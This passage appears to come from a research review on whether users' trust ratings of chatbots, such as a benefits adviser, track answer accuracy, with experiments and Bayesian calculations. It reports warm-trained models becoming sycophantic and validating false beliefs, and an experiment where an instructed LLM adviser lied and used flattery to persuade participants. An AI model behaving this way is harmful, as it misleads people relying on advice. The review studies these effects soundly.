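People who hold this view can accept that accuracy affects trust. They argue that ratings also change when accuracy stays the same, as in the example of the official-looking crest, and that nobody can tell from a score how much of it comes from these other influences. To correct for them, a builder would have to measure and subtract the separate effects of tone, layout, subject, users' general attitude to AI, and random citations, which raised trust in the experiment described earlier.

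### Accurate and inaccurate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay people trust accurate medical answers more than inaccurate ones. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where people ask registered physicians medical questions, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then judged whether everything in each AI answer was accurate, giving 3 points for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no". The 56% of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high accuracy, and the other 44% as low accuracy.

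The researchers chose 30 answers of each kind, along with 30 from doctors, and ran three experiments with 100 lay people each. After screening, 294 participants remained. In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is about chance.

In the second, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who wrote them. All the ratings below except validity are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

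| Rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the high-accuracy AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers (*p* = 0.005), but not significantly more than the low-accuracy AI answers (*p* = 0.156). Their intention to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three kinds of answer.

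Accuracy may still have made a difference. The high-accuracy answers did better than the low-accuracy ones on every row, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap in trust runs from just below zero to nearly half a point. But the measured gap of 0.20 points is too small to help a builder much. If each wrong answer lowers a rating by 0.20 points, a rise in the error rate from 3% to 6% lowers the average score by 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.006 points. To detect that drop, the builder would need more than 160,000 ratings from before the change and as many from after it, if ratings varied as much as in the earlier example that averaged 4.2.

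The gap in trust may be small partly because the gap in accuracy was small. An answer that got four "maybes" scored 8 and counted as low accuracy, even though no physician had found a false statement in it. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. Shekar and colleagues later compared the marks of three of these physicians with those of six others who did not know the source. Each group gave each answer three marks, for a maximum of 9 points. The AI answers averaged 7.00 for accuracy from the physicians who knew the source and 8.11 from those who did not. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers might therefore have passed a blind review.

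The doctors' answers are better evidence for the presentation view. Physicians who did not know the source rated the doctors' answers on HealthTap an average of 8.24 out of 9 for accuracy, but lay people trusted them least and found them hardest to understand. One doctor's advice on taping fingers, for example, misspells "circulation" and runs several sentences together. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that doctors tend to contribute to the forum voluntarily and probably aim to be useful rather than thorough. The result therefore doesn't show that people prefer AI to a doctor trying to give the best possible answer.

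In the third experiment, 100 people saw a note at the start saying that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The researchers chose the note at random, so it was often false. The table shows the average trust ratings.

| Who really wrote the answer | Labelled "doctor" | Labelled "AI" | Labelled "doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
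| AI, high accuracy | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| AI, low accuracy | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |

Labeling the high-accuracy AI answers as written by a doctor instead of an AI raised trust in them by 0.45 points, more than twice the gap in trust between high- and low-accuracy answers in the second experiment. The labels had no significant effect on trust in the low-accuracy answers or on whether people said they would follow any of the advice.

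GPT-3 is an early model, and participants only imagined being the patient. Current models make fewer errors, but the remaining errors are probably harder for a lay reader to spot, so it isn't clear whether the gap in trust would be larger or smaller today.

### Tone

The answers in Shekar and colleagues' experiments differed in many ways besides accuracy. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar deliberately varied the tone. The 477 adults in their study were told they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one of several sample prompts and received false information in either a highly conversational style or a less conversational one. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*.

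People trusted the assistant more when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar trace this to a common belief that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style brought that belief to mind less, so people were less wary of the assistant. Every answer was false, so differences in accuracy can't explain the higher ratings.

The experiment also tested ways for people to check the answer. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, others could click one if they wished, and the rest had no way to check. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of the participants who had the option clicked it.

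People who choose to check an answer may already doubt it, so some of them might have given lower ratings anyway. Participants who had to click are therefore a fairer test. If checking lowers trust in false answers, the builder of a benefits chatbot could learn more by separating the ratings of claimants who opened the linked page from the ratings of those who did not, because those who did not had little to judge except the presentation.

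Making a chatbot friendlier can make its answers worse. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to respond more warmly, then tested them on consequential tasks. The warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and the problem was especially bad when users expressed vulnerability. The warm models were also 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs, according to a summary of the research by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026).

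These researchers measured errors, not trust. But if a friendly style raises trust, as it did in Liao and Sundar's experiment, a builder who trains a chatbot to be warmer could raise both its trust score and its hallucination rate. A pleasant style is therefore not a dependable sign of accuracy, though some careful builders may achieve both.

### Disclaimers and subjects

Written disclaimers may affect trust as little as warning icons do. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs about medicine, finance and AI systems. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in ordinary text at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the paragraph and how much the disclaimer had influenced them, which gave 378 sets of ratings.

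| Disclaimer | Average influence reported |
|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Ordinary text at the end | 3.23 |
| Bold text at the end | 3.40 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |

The differences were not statistically significant, but the experiment was small, and the data are still consistent with a half-point effect between bold text and no disclaimer. The question was also a poor measure. People who saw no disclaimer should have answered 1, meaning no influence, but they averaged 3.12. They may have been rating something else, such as how cautious they felt.

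One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. Todkar calls this a "transparency paradox". This reaction could plausibly make a warning backfire, but the ratings don't show that disclaimers raised trust overall.

Trust differed significantly by subject (*p* < 0.01), averaging 4.15 for medical paragraphs, 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI. All the paragraphs began as GPT-4 drafts, so human versus AI authorship does not explain the gap. Todkar did not vary accuracy, so it is unclear whether the medical paragraphs deserved more trust or people expect medical information to be more reliable.

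A change in what users ask about can change a trust score. Suppose half of a chatbot's questions are about health and half about money, and users rate the health answers 4.15 on average and the money answers 3.85. The overall score is 4.00. If health questions rise to 80% of the total, the score rises to 4.09 without any change in the answers. A builder can avoid this by reporting a separate score for each subject.

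Todkar also found that persuasive wording doesn't always raise trust. Half of the paragraphs contained phrases such as "experts recommend" or "don't wait", and people trusted these paragraphs slightly less than the neutral ones (3.90 against 3.97). Todkar suggests that this well-educated group may have recognised the phrases as sales techniques. A builder therefore can't assume that persuasive wording always raises the trust score, which makes it even harder to subtract the effect of presentation from that score.

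### Who is giving the rating

Trust also depends on the person. Enock and Margetts asked each of 2,002 UK adults how much they trusted chatbots on two of six subjects. Using chatbots at least once a week was by far the strongest predictor of trust on every subject, ahead of age, gender, education and political views.

The study reports the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of trusting chatbots are the share of people who trust them divided by the share who do not. Regular users' odds were 3.27 times as high as other people's for information about elections, and 4.54 times as high for legal matters. About 68% of respondents were regular users, and 69% of all respondents trusted chatbots on legal matters, so the ratio implies that roughly 80% of regular users trusted them, compared with 46% of everyone else. Regular users were therefore less than twice as likely to trust chatbots on legal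 matters, not 4.54 times as likely.

The same pattern appeared in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, where trust in chatbots correlated at 0.33 with how often people used them. People with higher trust were also more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. These two effects cancelled out, so trust did not predict how many questions people answered correctly.

Regular users trust chatbots more, possibly because they have received good answers, in which case their trust would carry some information about accuracy. But they may have started using chatbots because they already trusted them, or a third factor, such as enthusiasm for new technology, may lead to both use and trust. A survey done at one point in time can't separate these explanations.

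Because trust is linked with use, a trust figure also depends on who takes the survey. Enock and Margetts recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and warn that they probably spend more time online than the general public. They cite a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, which found that only 35% of people use these tools weekly. If that share is right, and weekly users and other people trust chatbots at the same rates as in the survey, about 58% of the public would trust them on legal matters, rather than the survey's 69%.

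### When people who distrust the system leave

This problem is worse in surveys of a system's existing users, because people who distrust a chatbot tend to stop using it. Suppose 1,000 claimants try a benefits chatbot and would rate their trust as shown below. A month later, those who trusted it more are more likely to still be using it.

| Trust rating | Claimants who tried it | Still using it a month later |
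|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 180 |
| 4 | 300 | 240 |
| 3 | 250 | 125 |
| 2 | 150 | 30 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |
| **Average rating** | **3.35** | **3.94** |

The average has risen by 0.59 points, although nobody has changed their mind and the answers are the same. A builder who surveyed new users at launch and existing users a month later might think an update caused the rise.

Self-selection can also hide a fall in accuracy. Suppose an update introduces errors, and 60 of the remaining 585 claimants notice one, lower their rating to 1 and leave. If those 60 had previously given typical ratings, a survey of everyone would show the average falling from 3.94 to about 3.64. A survey of the people still using the chatbot would still show 3.94, because it would leave out the 60 who noticed an error.

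This also confounds comparisons between systems. If one chatbot's users have no alternative and another's can easily switch to a helpline, the second may get a higher trust score because more of its dissatisfied users have left. The difference would not indicate which chatbot is more accurate.

A builder can reduce the problem by inviting a random sample of everyone who ever started a chat to take the survey, including people who never came back. People who gave up on the chatbot may still ignore the invitation. Counting how many people return is less useful for benefits advice, because many claimants need only one answer.

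### Studies that varied accuracy as well

Defenders of trust scores have a good reply to much of this evidence: showing that style affects trust doesn't show that accuracy has no effect. A simple model makes the point. Suppose that

average trust = *a* + *b* × (share of answers that are right) + *c* × (friendliness of the style).

An experiment that changes only the style can estimate *c* but not *b*. Liao and Sundar's was one of these, since all the answers were false. If they had included correct answers, people might have trusted those much more. Todkar varied presentation and subject but not accuracy, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure trust.

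Yazan and colleagues varied accuracy by making half of the answers wrong, and style by randomly giving each participant either a neutral chatbot or a warm one. To create the warm answers, they had a model rewrite the neutral ones with emojis and emotional words, then added "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer of more help at the end. The results below are for agreement with the chatbot, not trust.

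| Change | Odds of choosing the chatbot's answer | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer instead of wrong | × 3.1 | < 0.001 |
| Warm instead of neutral, all answers | × 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Warm instead of neutral, wrong answers only | × 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Warm instead of neutral, right answers only | × 1.9 | 0.057 |

Accuracy had a clearer effect than warmth. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that warmth increased agreement with wrong answers, the only statistically significant result of the three for warmth. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost the same, so warmth may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

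That experiment supports the reply, but its participants could search the web, and 82 of the 199 opened outside pages other than AI tools on every one of the six questions. Some of the effect of accuracy may therefore come from what they found there. Accuracy would probably matter less among claimants who read an answer and open nothing else.

Shekar and colleagues' third experiment also varied presentation and accuracy together, putting each random label on both high- and low-accuracy answers. People trusted the high-accuracy answers more than the low-accuracy ones by 0.17 points when they thought the answers came from an AI, and by 0.46 points when they thought they came from a doctor. Only about 33 people saw each label, so the difference between those gaps could be due to chance. If it is real, presentation affects how strongly trust responds to accuracy, and a single value of *b* would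 not apply to every system.

Under this model, a trust score is most likely to be useful when a builder compares two versions of a chatbot that have the same style and surveys similar users about similar questions, because the effect of style then cancels out. A council choosing between two companies' chatbots can't rely on this, since their styles may differ. Even for a single builder, a new language model usually changes the tone along with the accuracy. The builder could have one program rewrite both versions' answers in the same style, much as Yazan and colleagues did to create their warm answers, and check that the facts had not changed before asking anyone to rate them.

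## Whether users can tell right advice from wrong without being told

People who defend trust scores and those who dismiss them disagree about whether users trust right advice more than wrong advice when nobody tells them which is which. Three sets of experiments published between July and November 2026 bear directly on this question because the researchers controlled whether the advice was wrong.

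### One answer, rated before and after the truth

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, with 5,151 US adults who used AI chatbots at least monthly. Each person spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer. The researchers randomly chose both the question, from the three below, and whether the answer was right.

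| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| How to care for a snake plant | Water sparingly, keep out of direct sun | Water every day, keep in direct sun |
| Acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 N | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Usual starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug | 100 mg twice a day | 500 mg twice a day |

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would trust the chatbot's responses. They then saw whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

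The study reports differences in trust as *d*, the gap between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Before the reveal, *d* between right and wrong answers was 0.084. If ratings follow a bell curve, a person who saw a right answer would report more trust than a person who saw a wrong one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the reveal, *d* was 1.935, which corresponds to about 91%.

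| Comparison | *d* for trust |
|---|---|
| Right answer against wrong, before the reveal | 0.084 |
| Gardening against maths | 0.105 |
| Confidence in words ("high" or "low") against a percentage | 0.132 |
| Maths against medicine | 0.149 |
| Source icons against a confidence percentage | 0.157 |
| Gardening against medicine | 0.254 |
| Right answer against wrong, after the reveal | 1.935 |

The difference in trust between right and wrong advice before users were told which was which is probably real (*p* = 0.003). It is tiny for these answers, though: with 5,151 people, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from about 0.03 to 0.14. Shekar and colleagues' experiment with medical answers was too small to establish whether lay people trusted accurate answers more.

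The labels had somewhat larger effects, but the comparison slightly overstates them. Warren and colleagues tested six designs, and of the 15 possible pairs, only the two in the table differed significantly in trust, so a typical change of label probably matters less.

The effect of stated confidence is easier to interpret, because the researchers randomly assigned whether a label or phrase expressed high or low confidence. Participants also rated how accurate they thought the answer was. These ratings averaged 3.77 for answers presented with high confidence and 3.62 for those presented with low confidence. In the same group of participants, ratings averaged 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones, so randomly assigned confidence affected ratings as much as correctness did.

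The subject of the question affected trust more than either. People trusted the chatbot least on the medical question, but participants in Todkar's experiment trusted medical paragraphs most, so a builder can't assume that a subject always moves trust scores in the same direction.

Among people who had seen some expression of confidence, average trust rose by 0.45 points after they learned the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points after they learned it was wrong. So the small gap in trust between right and wrong answers before the reveal wasn't because people didn't care whether the answer was right, or because a five-point scale couldn't register that they cared. The changes in trust may be larger than in ordinary use, because the instructions for the second rating reminded people of the verdict.

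The experiment's main weakness is that it used only three questions, with one right and one wrong answer to each. Having many participants makes the estimate precise for those answers, but three questions can't represent everything people ask. An outdated savings limit may be even harder to spot than bad advice about a snake plant, while an answer that contradicts a claimant's own award letter would be easy to spot. Participants also hadn't asked the questions themselves and didn't have to act on the answers, so they may have read them less carefully than someone whose rent depended on the advice.

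### Five conversations with the same adviser

People can't learn whether a chatbot is reliable from a single screenshot. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that gave them a chance to learn this. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, logic, probability and general knowledge. In one question, a jar of sourdough starter doubles in size every day and is full on day 10, and participants had to say when it was half full (day 9, not day 5). In the first experiment, participants got 49% right.

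Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, true or false, and allowed to lie. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

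Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did.

| Experiment | Feedback | Switched: adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
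| 4 (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People switched more in the first two experiments because the fifth question was one they had felt unsure about. In the third experiment, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average).

People who received feedback relied more on advisers who had been right. Without feedback, people who had heard four wrong arguments in a row followed the fifth about as often as people who had heard four right ones. The third experiment is the best evidence, because the researchers assigned feedback at random. In that experiment, the 10-point difference in favour of the always-wrong adviser without feedback could easily be chance. The sample is too small to rule out a real advantage of around 10 points for the always-right adviser, but an advantage like the 46 points seen with feedback is very unlikely.

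This fits the earlier finding by Yin and colleagues that people's trust responded to a model's accuracy after a screen showed them its results. Jones and colleagues add a comparison in which people did not get that information, and their trust did not respond to accuracy.

Even with feedback, 61% of people in the first experiment switched to the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times. Feedback mainly lowered reliance on bad advisers. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people accepted the AI adviser's answer the first time it disagreed with them, before it had any record, and a perfect record raised this only to 90%. A high trust score from a benefits chatbot's new users may therefore reflect the trust people start with rather than the chatbot's record.

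The fourth experiment also included human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Their record made little difference. When the adviser had always been right, 51% of people switched, compared with 45% when the adviser had been right half the time. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers got less credit for being right because they often explained even right answers badly.

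Users can learn how often an adviser is right without being able to recognise a wrong answer. In the fifth conversation of the third experiment, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer, so the 67% who switched after seeing a perfect record gave up a right answer that they had been almost sure of. Their trust was a fair response to the adviser's first four answers, but it led them to accept a wrong fifth answer. A chatbot that is right 97% of the time might deserve high trust from users who know its record, but their trust would not help the builder find the 3% of answers that are wrong.

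The experiments also compared advisers that differed widely in accuracy. Suppose instead that one benefits chatbot is wrong on 3% of answers and another on 6%, and that users always learn whether each answer was right. After four questions, about 89% of the first chatbot's users and 78% of the second's would have seen no errors, so most users of either would have the same reason to trust it.

### What people notice without feedback

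Some of Jones and colleagues' results suggest that users notice signs of accuracy on their own. After the last conversation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how often the adviser had been wrong and how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. The table shows the averages in the first two experiments.

| Adviser's record | Said wrong things, with feedback | Would follow, with feedback | Said wrong things, no feedback | Would follow, no feedback |
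|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Half right | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Always wrong | 5.6 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.9 |

Without feedback, people noticed some difference between the advisers. When rating how often each was wrong, they gave the always-right adviser a lower score (3.0) than the other two (4.0). But they gave the same score to the adviser that was right half the time and the one that was never right. Their willingness to follow the advice, which is closer to what a trust score measures, did not differ significantly among the three.

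The 3.0 against 4.0 result also did not replicate in the third experiment. People without feedback rated the always-wrong adviser as more deceptive and less persuasive, but they did not rate it as wrong more often. Users may have a vague sense that something is off, which shows up in their answers to different questions in different samples.

Asking users about errors seems to distinguish good advice from bad better than asking about trust, both in this research and in Warren and colleagues'. Before the reveal, Warren and colleagues' participants separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well when they rated accuracy (*d* = 0.161) as when they rated trust (0.084). Even with feedback, Jones and colleagues' students were almost as willing to follow an adviser that had been right half the time as one that had always been right (3.9 against 4.1), although they knew the first had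 made more errors. The builder of a benefits chatbot would probably learn slightly more from asking "How often do you think this assistant is wrong?" than "How much do you trust it?"

True claims were also more persuasive in the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record. In the first two experiments, when the adviser disagreed with participants, it persuaded 84% of them if its answer was true and 57% if it was false, although nobody had told them which answer was right.

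The advantage of true claims depended heavily on how sure people already were. Jones and colleagues combined results from all four experiments and estimated the advantage at about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points among people who were 90% confident. The difference arose mainly because people who were confident and right were hard to talk out of their answer. People who ask a benefits chatbot whether they qualify usually aren't already confident in the right answer.

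Participants' confidence was not a reliable guide on its own. They were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. People who described themselves as experienced in physics, logic or probability initially got more questions in those subjects right, but they were no better at resisting the adviser.

Conversation also seems to have helped people tell true answers from false ones. In the third experiment, some people saw only the adviser's one-line answer, with no argument. Without feedback, those people were no more likely to accept true answers than false ones in the first four rounds (25% against 32%). People who could ask questions accepted true answers much more often than false ones (81% against 48%). A chatbot that lets claimants challenge its reasoning might therefore get more informative ratings than one that gives a single reply.

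The conversations contained clues to whether the adviser was right. The researchers had a language model label the tactics in each one, after comparing its labels with two people's on a sample. The AI advisers made at least one false statement in 94% of conversations where they argued for a wrong answer, and in 7% of those where they argued for a right one. They also used calculations more often when they were right. But participants who resisted false claims early on did not become warier of the adviser in the fifth conversation. They seem to have kept their own answers without deciding that the adviser was unreliable.

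Flattery appears to have worked against them. People were more likely to switch when the adviser's opening message complimented their thinking, even after the researchers accounted for how the person had begun the conversation. This doesn't prove that compliments caused people to switch, because the researchers did not assign flattery at random.

People may be more used to spotting falsehoods from other people than from AI. In the fourth experiment, human advisers persuaded 65% of people when arguing for a true answer and 33% when arguing for a false one. The AI adviser persuaded 78% and 63%, a gap that fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.060). The difference between the human and AI gaps could still be due to chance. Human advisers were least persuasive when arguing for a false answer to a question they had themselves answered correctly.

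The study design limits how far these results apply to advice systems. Most participants were psychology students at one US university, and only students took part without feedback. They earned nothing for right answers. More importantly, the model was set up to persuade them of its assigned answer. A benefits chatbot that cites an outdated page isn't set up to mislead anyone, and it may correct the error when a claimant questions it. But its errors could be harder to notice, because most of the surrounding advice would be correct.

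### When "I don't know" was the better answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people decline to use a chatbot's advice when it is wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

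The researchers chose these details because online text seldom mentions them, and picked a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. Stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly, so the results don't measure how accurate AI is. The researchers wanted the advice to be wrong so that, if people stopped saying "I don't know", sensible reliance on a good source couldn't be the explanation.

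In the first study, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask the model for advice. In the fourth and last study, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, as it does in search engines with AI summaries. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining.

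| Group in the last experiment | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, no money at stake | 35% | 27% |
| No advice, money at stake | 39% | 27% |
| Wrong advice, no money at stake | 1% | 7% |
| Wrong advice, money at stake | 7% | 14% |

Participants who saw the advice gave more answers but got fewer right. The advice therefore not only filled gaps in their knowledge but also replaced answers that many of them would have got right. At the rates in the table, someone with money at stake would lose about 4 cents over the six questions without AI and about 39 cents with it.

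One experiment also asked people how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Without AI or money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 and 28% of answers were right, so on average people's confidence matched their accuracy closely. With AI, average confidence rose to 75.9 while the share of right answers fell to 10%. The experiment measured confidence in one's own answers, not trust in the system, but a builder who surveyed these people would find very few signs that their answers had become less accurate.

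Paying participants for accuracy helped somewhat. In the last experiment, it doubled the share of right answers among people who saw the AI advice but did not raise accuracy among people without AI, which counts against the idea that paid participants were simply looking up the answers. In the two experiments where people had to request advice, payment made them request it less often. Marcoccia and colleagues take these results as a sign that people can use their own judgement against AI advice but often don't.

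The money may also have just made people warier of all advice. The experiments can't separate general wariness from an ability to recognise errors, because they contained almost no right advice for people to accept. The researchers point out that nobody has tested whether people would decline so rarely if the advice were usually right. A claimant with her rent at stake has a stronger incentive than 10 cents, but she may have less knowledge to check the chatbot's answer against than someone who has seen the film.

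### Judging answers that people cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and asked whether an AI's answer to each was correct. Four of the answers were correct. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to solve, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw different explanations.

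| What people saw with the question | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

People who saw only the answer did little better than guessing. Adding an argument for the answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Only adding arguments on both sides clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers in this sample, from 53% to 47%. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so the margin of error on each accuracy figure is about 7 percentage points and the ranking of the five groups is uncertain.

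A model's internal confidence may indicate whether an answer is right even when its normal wording does not. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) define the discrimination gap as the difference between how well a model's internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and how well people do so from the text. Participants overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

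The models in that study are now old, but the result helps to explain why a random confidence label had such an effect in Warren and colleagues' experiment. People respond to expressed confidence whether or not it is justified. Users' ratings of a benefits chatbot would be a better guide to its accuracy if it said "I'm not sure" mainly when it was likely to be wrong than if it said so at random.

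Software can often tell right answers from wrong ones better than unaided users can. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published tests and finds that automated confidence scores usually have an AUC of 70% to 85% on realistic factual questions. Palod and colleagues' participants reached 53.8% on the same measure when they saw only the answer, though their problems were harder. Software also did much worse in some of the tests described earlier. Still, a builder deciding which answers to send to an expert would usually do better to start with an automated score than with a trust rating from someone who couldn't check the answer.

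### When trust is informative

In these experiments, trust followed accuracy closely only when a source people believed gave them the right answer soon after the advice. Without that feedback, people did best when they were already confident in the right answer and could argue with the adviser. Evidence can also help people with the training to judge it. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues did not know in advance that some of the advice was wrong, but their judgements of its citations still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones.

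Specialist advice rarely meets the first condition. Jones and colleagues note that results may come too late to learn from, and that a bad result can have many causes. If a benefits office rejects a claim, the chatbot may have been wrong about the rules, or the claimant may have left out a document. How soon the claimant could learn of an error depends on what she asked.

| Wrong advice about | When the claimant might find out |
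|---|---|
| Which documents to bring to an appointment | At the appointment |
| How much a weekly payment will be | When the first payment arrives |
| Whether she must report new savings | Months later, if the office reclaims money |
| Whether she qualifies, if the chatbot says no | Possibly never |

Users could get feedback by checking answers themselves. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Only 14 said they always verified the responses and 39 said they never did, so almost all of them check sometimes. About 81% said they had received inaccurate information in the previous 30 days. Users therefore do catch some errors, and their trust may reflect the ones they catch.

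Those are likely to be the easier ones, though. About 45% of the people surveyed were "quite" or "extremely" confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with the experiment, in which trust in right and wrong answers differed only slightly before the reveal. The survey covered different people, who had their own questions and time to look things up. But when Ding, Facciani and colleagues recorded how people used answers with citations, participants checked the citations on fewer than one in ten answers.

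No survey measures how often users of specialist advice get prompt and clear feedback. Such feedback is probably uncommon for questions about eligibility, legal deadlines and medical treatment. Users get feedback quickly on small practical questions, such as which form to use or whether an office is open, so their trust should follow accuracy more closely there. A builder could therefore report trust separately for questions whose answers users soon find out, but a high score on those questions would not be evidence about the others.

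The builder could also supply the feedback by having experts check some answers and telling users the results. Users' trust would then probably follow the chatbot's record more closely. But the builder would already have the experts' ratings, which measure accuracy directly.

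## How much a trust score should change an estimate of accuracy

Users who get no feedback trust right answers only slightly more than wrong ones, so a high rating is weak evidence that an answer is right. We can calculate how weak this evidence is, both for a single answer and for a whole system.

### One rating of one answer

Suppose experts have found that 80% of a benefits chatbot's answers are right. The odds that any one answer is right are then 80 to 20, or 4. When a user rates that answer, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

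new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance that a right answer gets that rating, divided by the chance that a wrong answer does. If ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, with averages *d* standard deviations apart, then

likelihood ratio = *e*^(*d* × *z*),

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the rating exceeds the midpoint between the two averages.

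Warren and colleagues found a *d* of 0.084 for trust before people learned the truth. With that *d*, a rating one standard deviation above the midpoint has a likelihood ratio of *e*^0.084 = 1.09, which raises the odds from 4 to 4.35 and the estimate from 80% to about 81%.

The table compares this with other evidence about a single answer. The physicians are the ones who judged CORA's citations in the dermatology experiment. The grader has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, as in the earlier examples.

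| Evidence about the answer | Likelihood ratio | New estimate, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating one standard deviation above the midpoint | 1.09 | 81.3% |
| Trust rating one standard deviation below it | 0.92 | 78.6% |
| User rates the answer's accuracy 5 out of 5 | 1.26 | 83.4% |
| At least two of three physicians find a supporting citation | 1.86 | 88.1% |
| Fewer than two physicians find one | 0.27 | 52.4% |
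| Automated grader passes the answer | 3.00 | 92.3% |
| Automated grader flags the answer | 0.14 | 36.4% |

Even a user's top score barely changes the estimate, while a mediocre grader's score changes it a lot. The rows for users assume that claimants judge benefits answers about as well as Warren and colleagues' participants judged three questions on other subjects, and that scores on a five-point scale follow a bell curve. A builder with enough answers marked right or wrong could instead count how often right and wrong answers got each score. If 44% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones got a 5, for example, the likelihood ratio of a 5 would be 1.1.

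Asking more people about the same answer helps up to a point. If 100 people rated it independently, *d* for their average would be ten times as large, at 0.84, and the AUC would be about 72% instead of 52%. But all 100 would see the same tone, length and subject. If such shared features account for a fraction *ρ* of the variation in ratings, then

*d* for the average of *n* ratings = *d* / √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

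With *ρ* at 5%, 100 raters would give an AUC of about 60%, and no number of raters would get it above 61%.

### The average rating of a whole system

A builder usually wants to know whether a new version is more accurate than the old one. Before learning the truth, Warren and colleagues' participants rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.776 on average and wrong answers at 3.628. If users rate each answer in the same way, a system that gets a share *p* of its answers right will have an average rating of

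3.628 + 0.148 × *p*.

A system that is 80% accurate would score 3.746, and one that is 90% accurate would score 3.761. Halving the number of wrong answers would therefore raise the score by about 0.015 points.

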